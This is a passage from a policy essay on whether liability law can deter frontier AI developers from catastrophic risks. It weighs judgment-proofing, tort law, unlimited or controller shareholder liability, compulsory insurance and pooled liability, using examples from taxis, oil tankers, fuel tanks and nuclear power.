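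A firm can also overspend on one kind of care because it has neglected another. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a shipowner who can buy navigation equipment to prevent a wreck and lifeboats to save people if one happens. An owner without lifeboats may have more to lose in a wreck, and so may spend more on navigation than would otherwise make sense. Similarly, an AI firm might work very hard to prevent an escape and do almost nothing to prepare for one.

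### Arranging to have less to lose

In practice, owners can choose how much of the firm's wealth to leave available to compensate victims, although the discussion so far has treated that wealth as fixed.

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) uses New York's taxi industry in the 1990s as an example. Accidents involving taxis and livery cars rose by 41 percent during the decade, and many injured people couldn't collect their court awards. Most of the city's 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance. Their most valuable asset was the medallion, a permit to operate worth about $275,000, and owners often borrowed so much against it that little of its value was left for other claimants. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

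Che and Spier explain the borrowing with an example. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will earn $200 in cash, with a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it charges no extra interest for risk, and victims can collect only the $200. If victims had first claim, they could collect the full $500, and the lender would charge 11 percent interest because it might not get its money back. The entrepreneur expects to make $180 in the first case and $150 in the second, and the $30 difference comes at the victims' expense.

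Giving the lender first claim can also make the entrepreneur more careful, because a cheaper loan leaves the entrepreneur with more to lose. Suppose $18 worth of effort would reduce the chance of an accident from 20 percent to 10 percent. With the cheaper loan, the entrepreneur has $200 to lose, so the effort is worth $20. With the more expensive loan, interest reduces that stake to $167, so the effort is worth only $16.70, less than the $18 it requires.

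The entrepreneur won't stop at borrowing $300, however. The entrepreneur can borrow another $200 against the expected cash and spend it, leaving nothing to lose and no reason to take care. Che and Spier therefore propose that lenders be paid before victims only up to a fixed amount of debt.

In 1990, Ringleb and Wiggins looked for evidence of this behavior across American industry. They measured hazard by how often an industry's workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens, and compared it with the entry of small firms after a sharp rise in potential liability to workers. Van 't Veld and colleagues report that the association was strong. Ringleb and Wiggins suggested that large companies had handed their most dangerous work to small ones with few assets. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations between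 1967 and 1980 to this practice.

That is a very large effect to infer from a comparison between industries. Van 't Veld and colleagues suggest that small firms may instead have entered because limited assets gave them a cost advantage over larger competitors, even if no large company had transferred any work. A 1992 follow-up by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb used the same data and found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries were doing fewer stages of production themselves. But Brooks found in 2002 that the oil industry had, on the whole, brought more stages in-house in response to liability. Cancers can also take decades to appear, so a small company may have closed before its workers can sue, whereas a sudden AI catastrophe would give owners less time to close the company first.

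The evidence from oil shipping is more concrete. Companies with only one ship owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991. The Oil Pollution Act, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills, passed only in 1990, so it may not explain most of the rise. But companies plainly reacted to the Act. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed, and a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage, and bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

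Small companies can't easily take over frontier AI development in the same way, because training a leading model is very expensive. Van ’t Veld and colleagues also found that liability favors large firms if a firm's total number of accidents doesn't rise as it grows. That condition may hold for AI, since much of the safety work on a model costs the same however many people use it. But a large company could put its riskiest models in a subsidiary that rents its computers and owns very little.

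### What the leading AI companies could pay

OpenAI already owns few physical assets, though nothing suggests that it planned this to avoid liability. In June 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no debt and had spent only $46 million on capital investment in a quarter. Its market value is far larger. CBS News's *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race* put it at $852 billion at about the same time, and by November it had reportedly reached $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

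Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's stock listing documents. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

After an AI disaster, a court would have more to collect from a company with other large businesses than from one that only sells AI, because those businesses could keep earning money. Alphabet and Meta sell advertising, and their annual reports for 2024 listed total assets of about $450 billion and $276 billion. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company, also has rockets and satellite services. The comparison assumes that the parent company is liable and not just a subsidiary.

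Frontier AI firms could pay for many serious accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether they would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion, an amount that insurers could mostly or fully cover. Anthropic has more than six times that amount in cash.

A disaster that killed enough people would cause more harm than either company could pay for. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million when weighing the costs and benefits of safety measures. At that rate, Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 9,600 deaths, and OpenAI's entire market value about 91,000. The $5 trillion catastrophe in the running example is equivalent to about 365,000 deaths. Courts usually award less than that rate for a death, so the legal bill would be smaller than the harm.

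Covid-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans, a loss of more than $16 trillion at the same rate. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers also estimated the cost to the United States at about $16 trillion, though they expected fewer deaths, and lost economic output made up nearly half of their total. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic on that scale, even the wealthiest developer could pay only a fraction of the cost.

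Victims couldn't collect anything close to OpenAI's $1.25 trillion market value, either. That value is mostly a forecast of future profits, as its rise of nearly $400 billion in about five months suggests. After a catastrophe, customers might leave, the government might halt the company's models, and buyers might not want, or be allowed, to own the system that caused the disaster. Victims could collect only the company's cash and whatever its remaining assets sold for.

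Victims would also have to share the remaining $131 billion with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If victims were owed $500 billion and suppliers claimed the full $800 billion on equal terms, victims would receive 38 percent of the remaining money, or about $50 billion. Suppliers could rent the computers to someone else, so their claims would probably be smaller.

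But deterrence depends on what the owners expect to lose. If a catastrophe made OpenAI's shares worthless, its owners would lose $1.25 trillion even if the victims collected almost nothing. The table applies this to the running example's precaution, which cuts the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point.

| What the owners would lose | What the precaution saves them | Expected harm a precaution must prevent per dollar for them to buy it |
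|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (running example) | $0.5 billion | $50 |
| $131 billion (Anthropic's cash alone) | $0.66 billion | $38 |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | $12.50 |
| $1.25 trillion (OpenAI's market value) | $6.25 billion | $4 |

OpenAI's owners would therefore want the company to spend $2 billion on this precaution. They would refuse if it cost $10 billion, although society would still gain $15 billion. The richest AI companies have much better incentives than the firm in the running example, so the argument for prison is weaker for them. That argument applies mainly to expensive precautions, even larger harms, and developers with less to lose.

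This is probably too favorable to the companies. Their shares might keep some value if nobody could prove who had caused the disaster, or if the government rescued them. A high valuation also makes caution more expensive, because a company that delays a new model may lose billions in business to its rivals.

### How much is left for tort law

Tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages, can give AI companies strong reasons to avoid harms they can pay for. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it can't give companies enough reason to avoid harms that exceed their financial resources. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for a very large harm because they consider an enormous bill unfair, which may weaken the incentive further. Van der Merwe and colleagues would supplement tort law with safety rules that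 companies must follow before anything goes wrong.

In 2026, Ramakrishnan added that the threat of bankruptcy can make a developer more reckless after a first disaster. Suppose a firm with $100 billion expects to lose a $300 billion lawsuit in two years. Its owners will be left with nothing unless it earns more than $200 billion first. If the firm rushed out a new system with a 10 percent chance of earning $500 billion, the owners would have $300 billion if it succeeded, or $30 billion on average. If it failed and did further harm, they would be no worse off. A negligence rule may help a little, because a jury may be less sympathetic to a firm that kept taking risks.

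Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that no court could enforce ordinary damages for the largest catastrophes, because the award would bankrupt the developer or the disaster might leave no working legal system to impose it. But Weil thinks courts could solve most of the problem by charging developers for catastrophic risks that smaller accidents reveal, and still wants tort law to be the main way of governing AI.

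Weil also prefers strict liability to negligence. A negligence rule requires only established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so developers need a reason to invent better methods. This argument is persuasive for accidents that developers can pay for. Under strict liability, a firm with $131 billion that could cause a $50 billion accident has a strong reason to look for new precautions. If the accident could do $5 trillion of harm, preventing it would save the firm at most $131 billion, about one thirty-eighth of the harm. Ramakrishnan's case for negligence is stronger for accidents that large, provided that courts can identify the right precautions.

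Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule will be enough for harms of that size, and mainly wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work in advance. Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for damages if their company causes a catastrophe without hiring independent experts to investigate the risk. Officers and directors could pay for even less of the harm than the company could, but the threat of liability would fall on the people who decide whether to hire the experts.

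## Making shareholders liable without limit

The second premise of the argument for prison is that no one can readily enlarge the pool of money at risk. The most direct way to enlarge it would be to repeal limited liability for accidents, so that victims could also claim what shareholders own outside the company. An AI company's shareholders, unlike its officers and directors, may together own many times what the company does. In the running example, victims would need access to another $300 billion to make the precaution worth buying.

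In 1991, the American law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that shareholders of every company, large or small, should be liable without limit for the harm it causes. They would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who, unlike the residents beside a fuel tank, can look at a company's finances and charge more if it seems risky.

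### A share of the unpaid bill

Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule of *pro rata liability*, the company pays first, and each shareholder then owes a share of the unpaid damages equal to their share of the stock. In their example, a wealthy investor owns 5 percent of a hotel company, and two hoteliers with little money own the rest. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for, so the investor owes $10 million. Under *joint and several liability*, the usual rule for partnerships, victims could demand the whole $200 million from the investor.

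Joint liability usually collects more, but it makes shares awkward to trade. An owner's potential loss depends on how rich the other owners are, so each owner has a reason to keep checking the others' wealth. The same share is also worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one. Pro rata liability avoids both problems, because someone with 1 percent of the stock owes 1 percent of the unpaid damages whoever owns the other 99. But the hotel's victims lose whatever the hoteliers can't pay of their $190 million.

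Because shares change hands constantly, the law also has to decide which shareholders are liable. If liability fell on whoever owned the stock on the day of the judgment, shareholders would sell it or give it away to people with no money as soon as a ruinous claim looked likely. Holding liable whoever owned it when the harm occurred would prevent that, but asbestos injures people over ten or twenty years, and former shareholders could never be sure they were free of the risk. Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a compromise, which assigns liability to whoever owns the stock when victims file claims, when managers learn that such claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor, whichever happens first. People who buy the stock after that date take on none of the old liability.

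If an AI catastrophe were sudden, it would be fairly easy to choose the date that determines which shareholders are liable. But an investor who suspected in March that a developer had skipped its safety tests could sell in April and owe nothing for a disaster in June. The buyer would be liable instead, and would have paid too much for the shares unless the price already reflected that suspicion.

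### How the risk would reach managers

Most shareholders in a large company never make decisions about safety. Hansmann and Kraakman expected that, under unlimited liability, the share price would reflect the risk of harm and so put pressure on the people who do make those decisions.

Suppose the firm in the running example would be worth $100 billion if a catastrophe were impossible, and its owners could pay any judgment in full. A 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion bill would reduce the value of the shares to $50 billion. The precaution costs $2 billion and reduces the expected bill by $25 billion, so buying it would raise the shares' value to $73 billion. Under limited liability, the same purchase would lower their value from $99 billion to about $97.5 billion. An executive who owned stock would therefore gain from the precaution only if shareholders were liable without limit.

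The rule would also affect which companies exist. If the chance of catastrophe were above 2 percent and the firm could not reduce it, the expected bill would exceed the firm's value, and no solvent investor would want the shares at any price. Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out that the rule would affect which companies exist even if managers ignored their shareholders, because fewer companies with uncontrollable managers would find investors in dangerous industries. But some of the lost companies might have been good for society, since AI developers can't charge for all the benefits they bring.

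Hansmann and Kraakman answered the common objection that it is pointless to bill shareholders who can't control the managers. They gave the example of a company that has $2 billion and does $3 billion of harm. If lack of control excuses its shareholders from paying the last billion, it should also excuse them from the first two, which they already lose when their shares become worthless. Hansmann and Kraakman allowed an exception for managers who care only about building an empire, who would fear the company's bankruptcy but would not mind how much more its owners lost afterwards.

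Hansmann and Kraakman thought few companies worked like that. Frontier AI companies may be more likely to than most, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may legally weigh a stated mission against shareholders' interests. Share prices also can't reflect dangers that investors don't know about. Investors with more to lose would demand better information, but the developer may not have it, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face breach showed.

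### Collecting from thousands of owners

Hansmann and Kraakman assumed that a judgment would seldom exceed a public company's value by more than five times. At that level, an investor with 5 percent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000, and an institution with 0.2 percent of its assets in the stock would owe 1 percent of its assets. They compared losses of this size with ordinary swings in the market.

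The damage from a $5 trillion catastrophe would exceed the example firm's assets by 49 times their value. The small investor would owe $245,000, far more than their whole portfolio. The institution would owe 9.8 percent of its assets, which it could pay. Most of the money would therefore have to come from large, diversified holders.

But the firm would buy the precaution even if its shareholders were liable for much less than the full $5 trillion. Many American states in the nineteenth century made shareholders liable for two or three times their stake, and a modern legislature could also set a multiple. If shareholders owed up to three times what their stock had been worth before the disaster, the small investor would owe at most $15,000, and the owners together would owe exactly the missing $300 billion. Capped liability would frighten small savers much less than unlimited liability.

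Some shareholders would not pay what they owed. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders of failed American banks could owe an extra sum equal to the face value of their shares. *Limited Liability* (Carney 1998), a review of the research, reports that Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller found that this system collected 50.8 percent of the money demanded. They considered that a success, because many of the shareholders were probably insolvent. At the same rate, a legislature would have to demand about $590 billion, nearly six times the value of the firm, to raise $300 billion. A catastrophe that damaged the whole economy might leave shareholders no better able to pay than the bank investors of the 1930s.

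The cost of pursuing so many people was one of the main objections to the proposal. Janet Cooper Alexander, a law professor at Stanford, argued that existing rules on jurisdiction and on conflicts between state laws would prevent any single state from adopting it. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) replied in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability* that Congress could act instead, which Alexander had also shown to be possible. A federal law could send all the claims from one disaster to a single court, stop shareholders from arguing the case again, and charge the costs of collection to those who refused to pay. Shareholders could then usually dispute only how many shares they had owned on a certain day. This answers the legal objection well, although Hansmann and Kraakman admitted that Congress would not pass such a law easily.

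### Shares that move out of reach

A more serious objection came from Alexander's colleague Joseph Grundfest, in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992). Grundfest predicted that shares in dangerous companies would end up with people whom no court could make pay. Some would live in countries that refuse to enforce American judgments, and others would own too little stock to be worth pursuing. Companies could also raise money through convertible bonds and other securities that work much like shares but aren't legally shares. A bank could set up a fund that held only the dangerous companies' stock and issued no shares of its own. Ordinary investors would use financial contracts to get almost the same returns without the liability.

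Hansmann and Kraakman thought judges could deal with the artificial schemes by treating substitutes for shares as shares whenever a company had plainly used them to escape liability. They doubted that a company could place most of its stock with a few gamblers, who would have to be rich enough to buy a chemical plant, too poor to pay for the damage from an explosion, willing to risk bankruptcy, and able to run the plant. Lenders would also hesitate to finance specialized equipment that nobody else could use.

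They found foreign shareholders much harder to deal with. They suggested a quota for risky industries that would require at least 60 percent of shareholders to be American residents, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, or residents of countries that let American courts collect. A company could avoid the quota by buying a very large amount of insurance. They acknowledged that the 60 percent figure was arbitrary.

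The gambler problem looks manageable in frontier AI, because a few reckless investors could not easily buy a trillion-dollar company. The other two problems are more realistic. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, have invested in OpenAI, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Amazon made its early investments in Anthropic through convertible notes for ordinary business reasons, so a court looking for deliberate evasion might not have treated it as an owner before the notes became shares.

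### Would anyone still buy the shares?

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) draws on Henry Manne's older argument that large public companies could not exist without limited liability. If every share put an investor's whole fortune at risk, rich people would avoid small investments, hold stock in fewer companies and watch each of them more closely. The stock market would lose much of its money and its ability to spread risk.

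The risk to diversified investors is a strong argument against joint liability. Under a pro rata rule, however, someone with 0.01% of the stock owes only 0.01% of the bill, so investors can still protect themselves by buying small amounts of many companies. *Limited liability and shares' pricing* used a standard model of how investors price risk and concluded that pro rata liability keeps the advantages of limited liability for pricing and trading shares. Hansmann and Kraakman responded to the fear of unlimited bills by noting that every driver already risks one, yet few buy unusually generous insurance.

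They conceded that large stakes would become less attractive. An investor with 20 percent of a risky company would have a great deal to lose, so fewer investors would hold blocks that large. Large shareholders often keep managers in check, so the reform could leave fewer owners well placed to insist on safety.

The historical evidence mostly supports Hansmann and Kraakman, but little of it concerns catastrophes. California had pro rata shareholder liability from 1849 and applied it to companies from other states too. Voters removed it from the state constitution in November 1930, and the legislature repealed the matching statute in 1931, according to a later opinion of the Supreme Court of California. According to *Limited Liability in California*, the state was almost unique in keeping shareholder liability long enough for large, publicly traded companies to appear. The rule evidently did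 not seriously harm the state's industry. However, California might have grown faster without it, and shareholders in that period rarely faced large bills for accidents.

American Express, a more recent example, was a joint stock company whose shareholders had unlimited pro rata liability until 1965. At its peak it had about 25,000 shareholders, only one of whom held as much as 10 percent. Carney reports that a 1995 study by Peter Grossman found no difficulty in trading the shares and no unusual pricing. But American Express sold traveler's checks and credit cards, which can't injure thousands of people. In 1963, claimants sued it for more than twice its net assets because it had vouched for supplies of soybean oil, and two years later it adopted limited liability. Carney doubts that investors foresaw such a risk, so the normal trading and pricing may show only that they thought the liability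 would never matter.

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, shareholders of some Scottish banks were jointly liable without limit. These banks gave depositors a list of shareholders instead of information about the bank's assets. From the start of the nineteenth century, banks with limited liability were on average ten times as large, and the unlimited-liability banks all switched to limited liability when they could choose. However, another study found that the unlimited-liability banks together held most of Scotland's banking assets and paid their shareholders higher returns, so investors apparently accepted the risk in exchange for more money.

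### Parent companies and pollution

The best evidence that owners' liability changes behavior comes from parent companies. In 1998, the US Supreme Court narrowed when a parent must pay to clean up toxic waste left by an insolvent subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts had held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. After the ruling, a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

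Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the decision as a natural experiment, comparing plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where the narrower rule already applied. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a change in one company or product is less likely to explain the result.

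Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste onto the ground than the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production. Output and employment did not noticeably change, so the plants polluted more to make the same amount. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where a parent's protection matters most, and in companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk. Shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1 percent around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

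Those details fit the theory closely, and the study is good evidence that shielding an owner makes a dangerous business less careful. But a change of 5 to 9 percent is fairly small. The owners were also companies with direct power over their subsidiaries, so the results are much weaker evidence about thousands of scattered investors. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, 39 percent more toxic emissions for each additional layer of companies in a corporate group. That is only an association, though, and groups with dirtier factories may create more layers.

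For AI, this evidence supports making parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause, so that a company like Alphabet could not avoid liability by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. This would be much simpler than billing millions of shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman warned that a rule for wholly owned subsidiaries alone would be easy to avoid, because a parent could sell 5 percent of the shares to the public. Partly for that reason, they wanted a general rule, though they expected it to reach shareholders of public companies rarely.

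### Who owns the leading AI developers

OpenAI said when it restructured in October 2025 that Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that appoints its directors, owned 26 percent. Employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. Later fundraising has probably reduced the two largest stakes. Amazon and Google own large parts of Anthropic. Alphabet and Meta have vast numbers of shareholders, including most people with an index fund, although the companies' founders control the votes.

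Suppose the firm in the running example had the same owners as OpenAI did in October 2025, and the law made them liable for another $300 billion. Microsoft would owe $81 billion, less than its profit for the year to June 2025. Employees and other investors would owe a combined $141 billion. The Foundation would owe $78 billion and could probably pay little of it, because most of its wealth is OpenAI stock.

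Without a cap on liability, Microsoft's share of the unpaid $4.9 trillion would be about $1.3 trillion. If courts could collect just under a quarter of that, Microsoft alone would cover the missing $300 billion. The second premise is therefore weak for a developer with owners this rich, because the money exists, much of it belongs to American companies, and the law puts it out of victims' reach.

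Even with the money in the pool, the owners who make the decisions may not want the precaution. It is worth buying for a shareholder only if they have at least $3 outside the firm for every $1 of its stock. Microsoft and a typical index fund easily meet that condition, but the Foundation, most employees, and a founder whose fortune is all in the company do not. The Foundation, which has the power to choose OpenAI's directors, is therefore among the owners with the least to lose from a larger judgment. Its charitable purpose may make it careful anyway, but unlimited liability would give it little further incentive.

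Some large investors would favor the precaution even under today's law. A fund might have $1 trillion spread across the economy, including 5 percent of the firm. If the catastrophe would take 5 percent off the value of everything the fund owns, the precaution saves the fund $250 million on average and costs it $100 million. The fund would come out ahead without any court making it pay for the harm, but it would have to persuade the owners of the other 95 percent of the firm.

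### Billing only the owners in control

*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) calls for a federal law that would make those who control a company liable for its torts and leave passive investors protected. The law would cover the whole economy, but LoPucki lists AI first among the technologies that could produce ever-larger disasters. The proposal develops a 2002 article by Nina Mendelson, who would have made shareholders liable if they were able to control a company. LoPucki would require actual control, and would include controllers who own no shares.

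Holding controllers liable would solve several problems with pro rata liability. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. Liability would fall on whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act, so a controller who cut safety tests in March could not escape it by selling in April. To answer Grundfest's objection, LoPucki would require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the jurisdiction of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States, and would shut out those who left a judgment unpaid. Losing access to the American market is a serious threat to anyone who wants to sell AI there.

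LoPucki predicts that the companies behind these technologies will have almost no assets that victims can claim. Anthropic has plenty of cash, so the prediction doesn't fit it, but it might fit a subsidiary that another developer set up for its riskiest work.

Controller liability would also suit some AI companies much better than others, and would work best where a parent company or a very rich founder is plainly in charge. At OpenAI, a court might decide that the controller was the chief executive or the Foundation, which has little money outside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to elect a majority of the company's directors, but the trustees have no financial stake in the company. If the trustees counted as controllers, they could be financially ruined by a business they don't profit from. Sensible people might refuse the job, and the company would lose a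 check on its pursuit of profit.

Congress is unlikely to pass any such reform. In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (2004), Glynn called removing shareholders' protection a political nonstarter and noted that the states had spent two decades extending limited liability to new kinds of business. The main AI bills of 2026 put liability on developers, not their shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman recommended a delay of about two years before shareholders became liable, so that people could rearrange their savings and companies could buy insurance. That delay would be reasonable in most industries, but AI developers could train several generations of models in the meantime.

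### When the owners' money runs out too

Unlimited liability moves the limit on deterrence from the firm's wealth to its owners' wealth. If a new law put $1 trillion of the owners' money at risk in the running example, they would pay up to $5 billion for the precaution, a fifth of its value to society. If the harm were a pandemic costing $16 trillion, they would still pay no more than $5 billion, though the same reduction in risk would be worth $80 billion.

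The worst disasters would also reduce the shareholder wealth available to compensate victims. Shareholders' other wealth consists largely of stock in other companies, houses and claims on governments, all of which could lose value together. And the threat of liability would not deter someone who expects to lose everything in a catastrophe anyway, or to die in it.

Glynn's alternative was to make a company's highest-ranking officers liable for its torts, because they control the risks and every company must have at least one. But no officer has $300 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman had already explained that when liability far exceeds a manager's wealth, a cautious manager may spend too much on safety or resign, while a bolder one may take a very high salary to run a dangerous business, knowing that bankruptcy limits the loss.

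Bankruptcy does not shorten a prison sentence, so the bold manager's calculation would not work against imprisonment. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted that criminal liability may be necessary for serious corporate offenses that are hard to detect. They rejected it as a general replacement for making companies and shareholders pay, because threatening individual managers is too costly. Their answer is persuasive for harms up to five times a company's value, since shareholders could usually pay for them. It is much less persuasive for a harm too large for the shareholders to pay for, because no better-funded defendant remains.

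## Insurance, pooled liability and damages for near misses

A law could require an AI developer to buy insurance, which would put an insurer's money at risk as well as shareholders', or require rival developers to pay what the developer can't. Courts could also make developers pay damages for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while they are still solvent. If any of these measures worked well enough, the second premise of the argument for prison would fail.

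### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A firm that can't pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy liability insurance, so legislators have to require it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two requirements. A minimum asset rule bars anyone with assets below a set level from a dangerous activity. An insurance rule lets them take part if their assets and insurance cover together reach that level.

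Suppose someone with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is only $1,000. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so they are more likely to stay out of an activity that isn't worth its risks. They may also take more care, because cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would take $500 off the premium, whereas without insurance it would reduce their expected liability by only $100.

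They save that $500 only if the insurer can observe their care. If the insurer charges careful and careless customers the same, insurance makes people less careful. Someone with $200,000 who causes $100,000 of harm would lose only $20,000 if they had $80,000 of cover. Even if the harm is large enough to bankrupt them despite the insurance, paying a $30,000 premium reduces what they have to lose from $200,000 to $170,000. A minimum asset rule has neither effect, so it can work better when insurers can't observe care. But it shuts out people whose activity would have done more good than harm. Shavell concluded that firms should insure against the full harm if insurers can observe their care and the firms can borrow against future profits to pay the premium.

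In the running example, the firm needs a little over $300 billion of cover before the $2 billion precaution is worth buying. That is more than a quarter of the $1.1 trillion that all American property and casualty insurers hold in reserve against losses, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The same paper puts the most cover that any one company can buy at about $20 billion, while Weil estimated about $10 billion in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. With $20 billion of cover, the precaution would take $100 million off a fair premium, so it would be worth $600 million to the firm instead of $500 million.

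Insurance on this scale could even weaken the firm's incentives to prevent smaller accidents. A firm with $100 billion could pay for a $20 billion accident itself, and would have good reason to avoid one. If an insurer paid instead and couldn't see how careful the firm was, the firm would have much less reason to avoid the accident. Weil would prevent this by starting the cover only after the developer had spent all its own assets.

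### Fuel tanks and oil wells

The best evidence on compulsory insurance comes from much smaller harms. Rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in 1988 require owners of underground fuel tanks to carry at least $1 million of cover per leak or join a state fund with comparable cover, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used fourteen years of site-level records to study a state that closed its fund, which meant owners had to turn to private insurers. The frequency of leaks fell by more than 20 percent. Over eight years, the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks and avoided over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

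Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. Since the state fund had offered similar cover, the improvement came from how insurers priced the risk, not from extra money. This supports Shavell's point about observing care. An insurer can find out a fuel tank's age and material and has thousands of past leaks to learn from, but it has no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

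Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explained why insurance could work better than fines or safety rules for underground storage tanks. Small owners escaped fines by going bankrupt, and ignored the rules because regulators couldn't afford to monitor everyone. Only the bankruptcy problem carries over to frontier AI, because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to monitor.

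*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a similar requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. A 2001 law made them buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, at a price that depended partly on their safety record, according to the American Economic Association. Boomhower used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small producers' environmental results improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better records.

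The law worked partly by moving dangerous work to companies that could pay for the damage. Frontier AI has no larger group of companies that could take over. The Texas requirement also did not cover all the costs. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reported that the amount of cover depends on how many wells a company has, and that 31 Texas companies that went bankrupt in one year of the pandemic abandoned wells that taxpayers may have to pay to plug.

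### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a new technology that could cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required utilities to carry insurance, capped their liability, and promised government help with losses above the insured amount. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends similar rules for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, victims could not sue anyone else, and developers would have to carry insurance up to a cap well above what they could pay alone.

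The nuclear insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs engineers, inspects plants and charges more for the ones it considers riskier. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that the insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster, at least when they can inspect the equipment. But they kept their own stake small, and after inflation the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957.

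Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would not make AI developers more careful, and would only make them do less. That depends on what the precautions cost, since the precaution in the running example is worth buying only when more than $400 billion is at stake. Weil objects to the nuclear model because regulators can manage the risk above the cap with safety rules for reactors, but have no equivalent rules for highly capable AI.

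*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) proposes a narrower requirement. The few leading developers would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and could not buy it from insurers they owned individually. Commercial insurers would probably not sell much more than $500 million of such cover. Trout would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together, and would force insurers to form a pool if the developers failed to agree.

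A $2 billion policy would add almost nothing to the financial incentive to take precautions. In the running example, the precaution would lower a fair premium by $10 million, half of one percent of the precaution's cost. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that insurance would do little about the largest developers' limited assets. Insurance is expected to help mostly in other ways. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that skipped basic safety measures, pay for research that all developers could use, and act as a check on overconfident founders.

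An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter a great deal, because a developer without cover would have to stop work. Cover would be much like a license from a private inspector. Trout's preferred insurer, though, is a mutual whose owners would have to pay for any precaution it demanded. They might agree to inexpensive measures that protect the industry's reputation, but they would have little reason to impose a $2 billion precaution on themselves.

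### Making rivals pay

American nuclear operators also insure one another. After a serious accident at any plant, all of them must contribute, which brings the money available to about $16 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would owe the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

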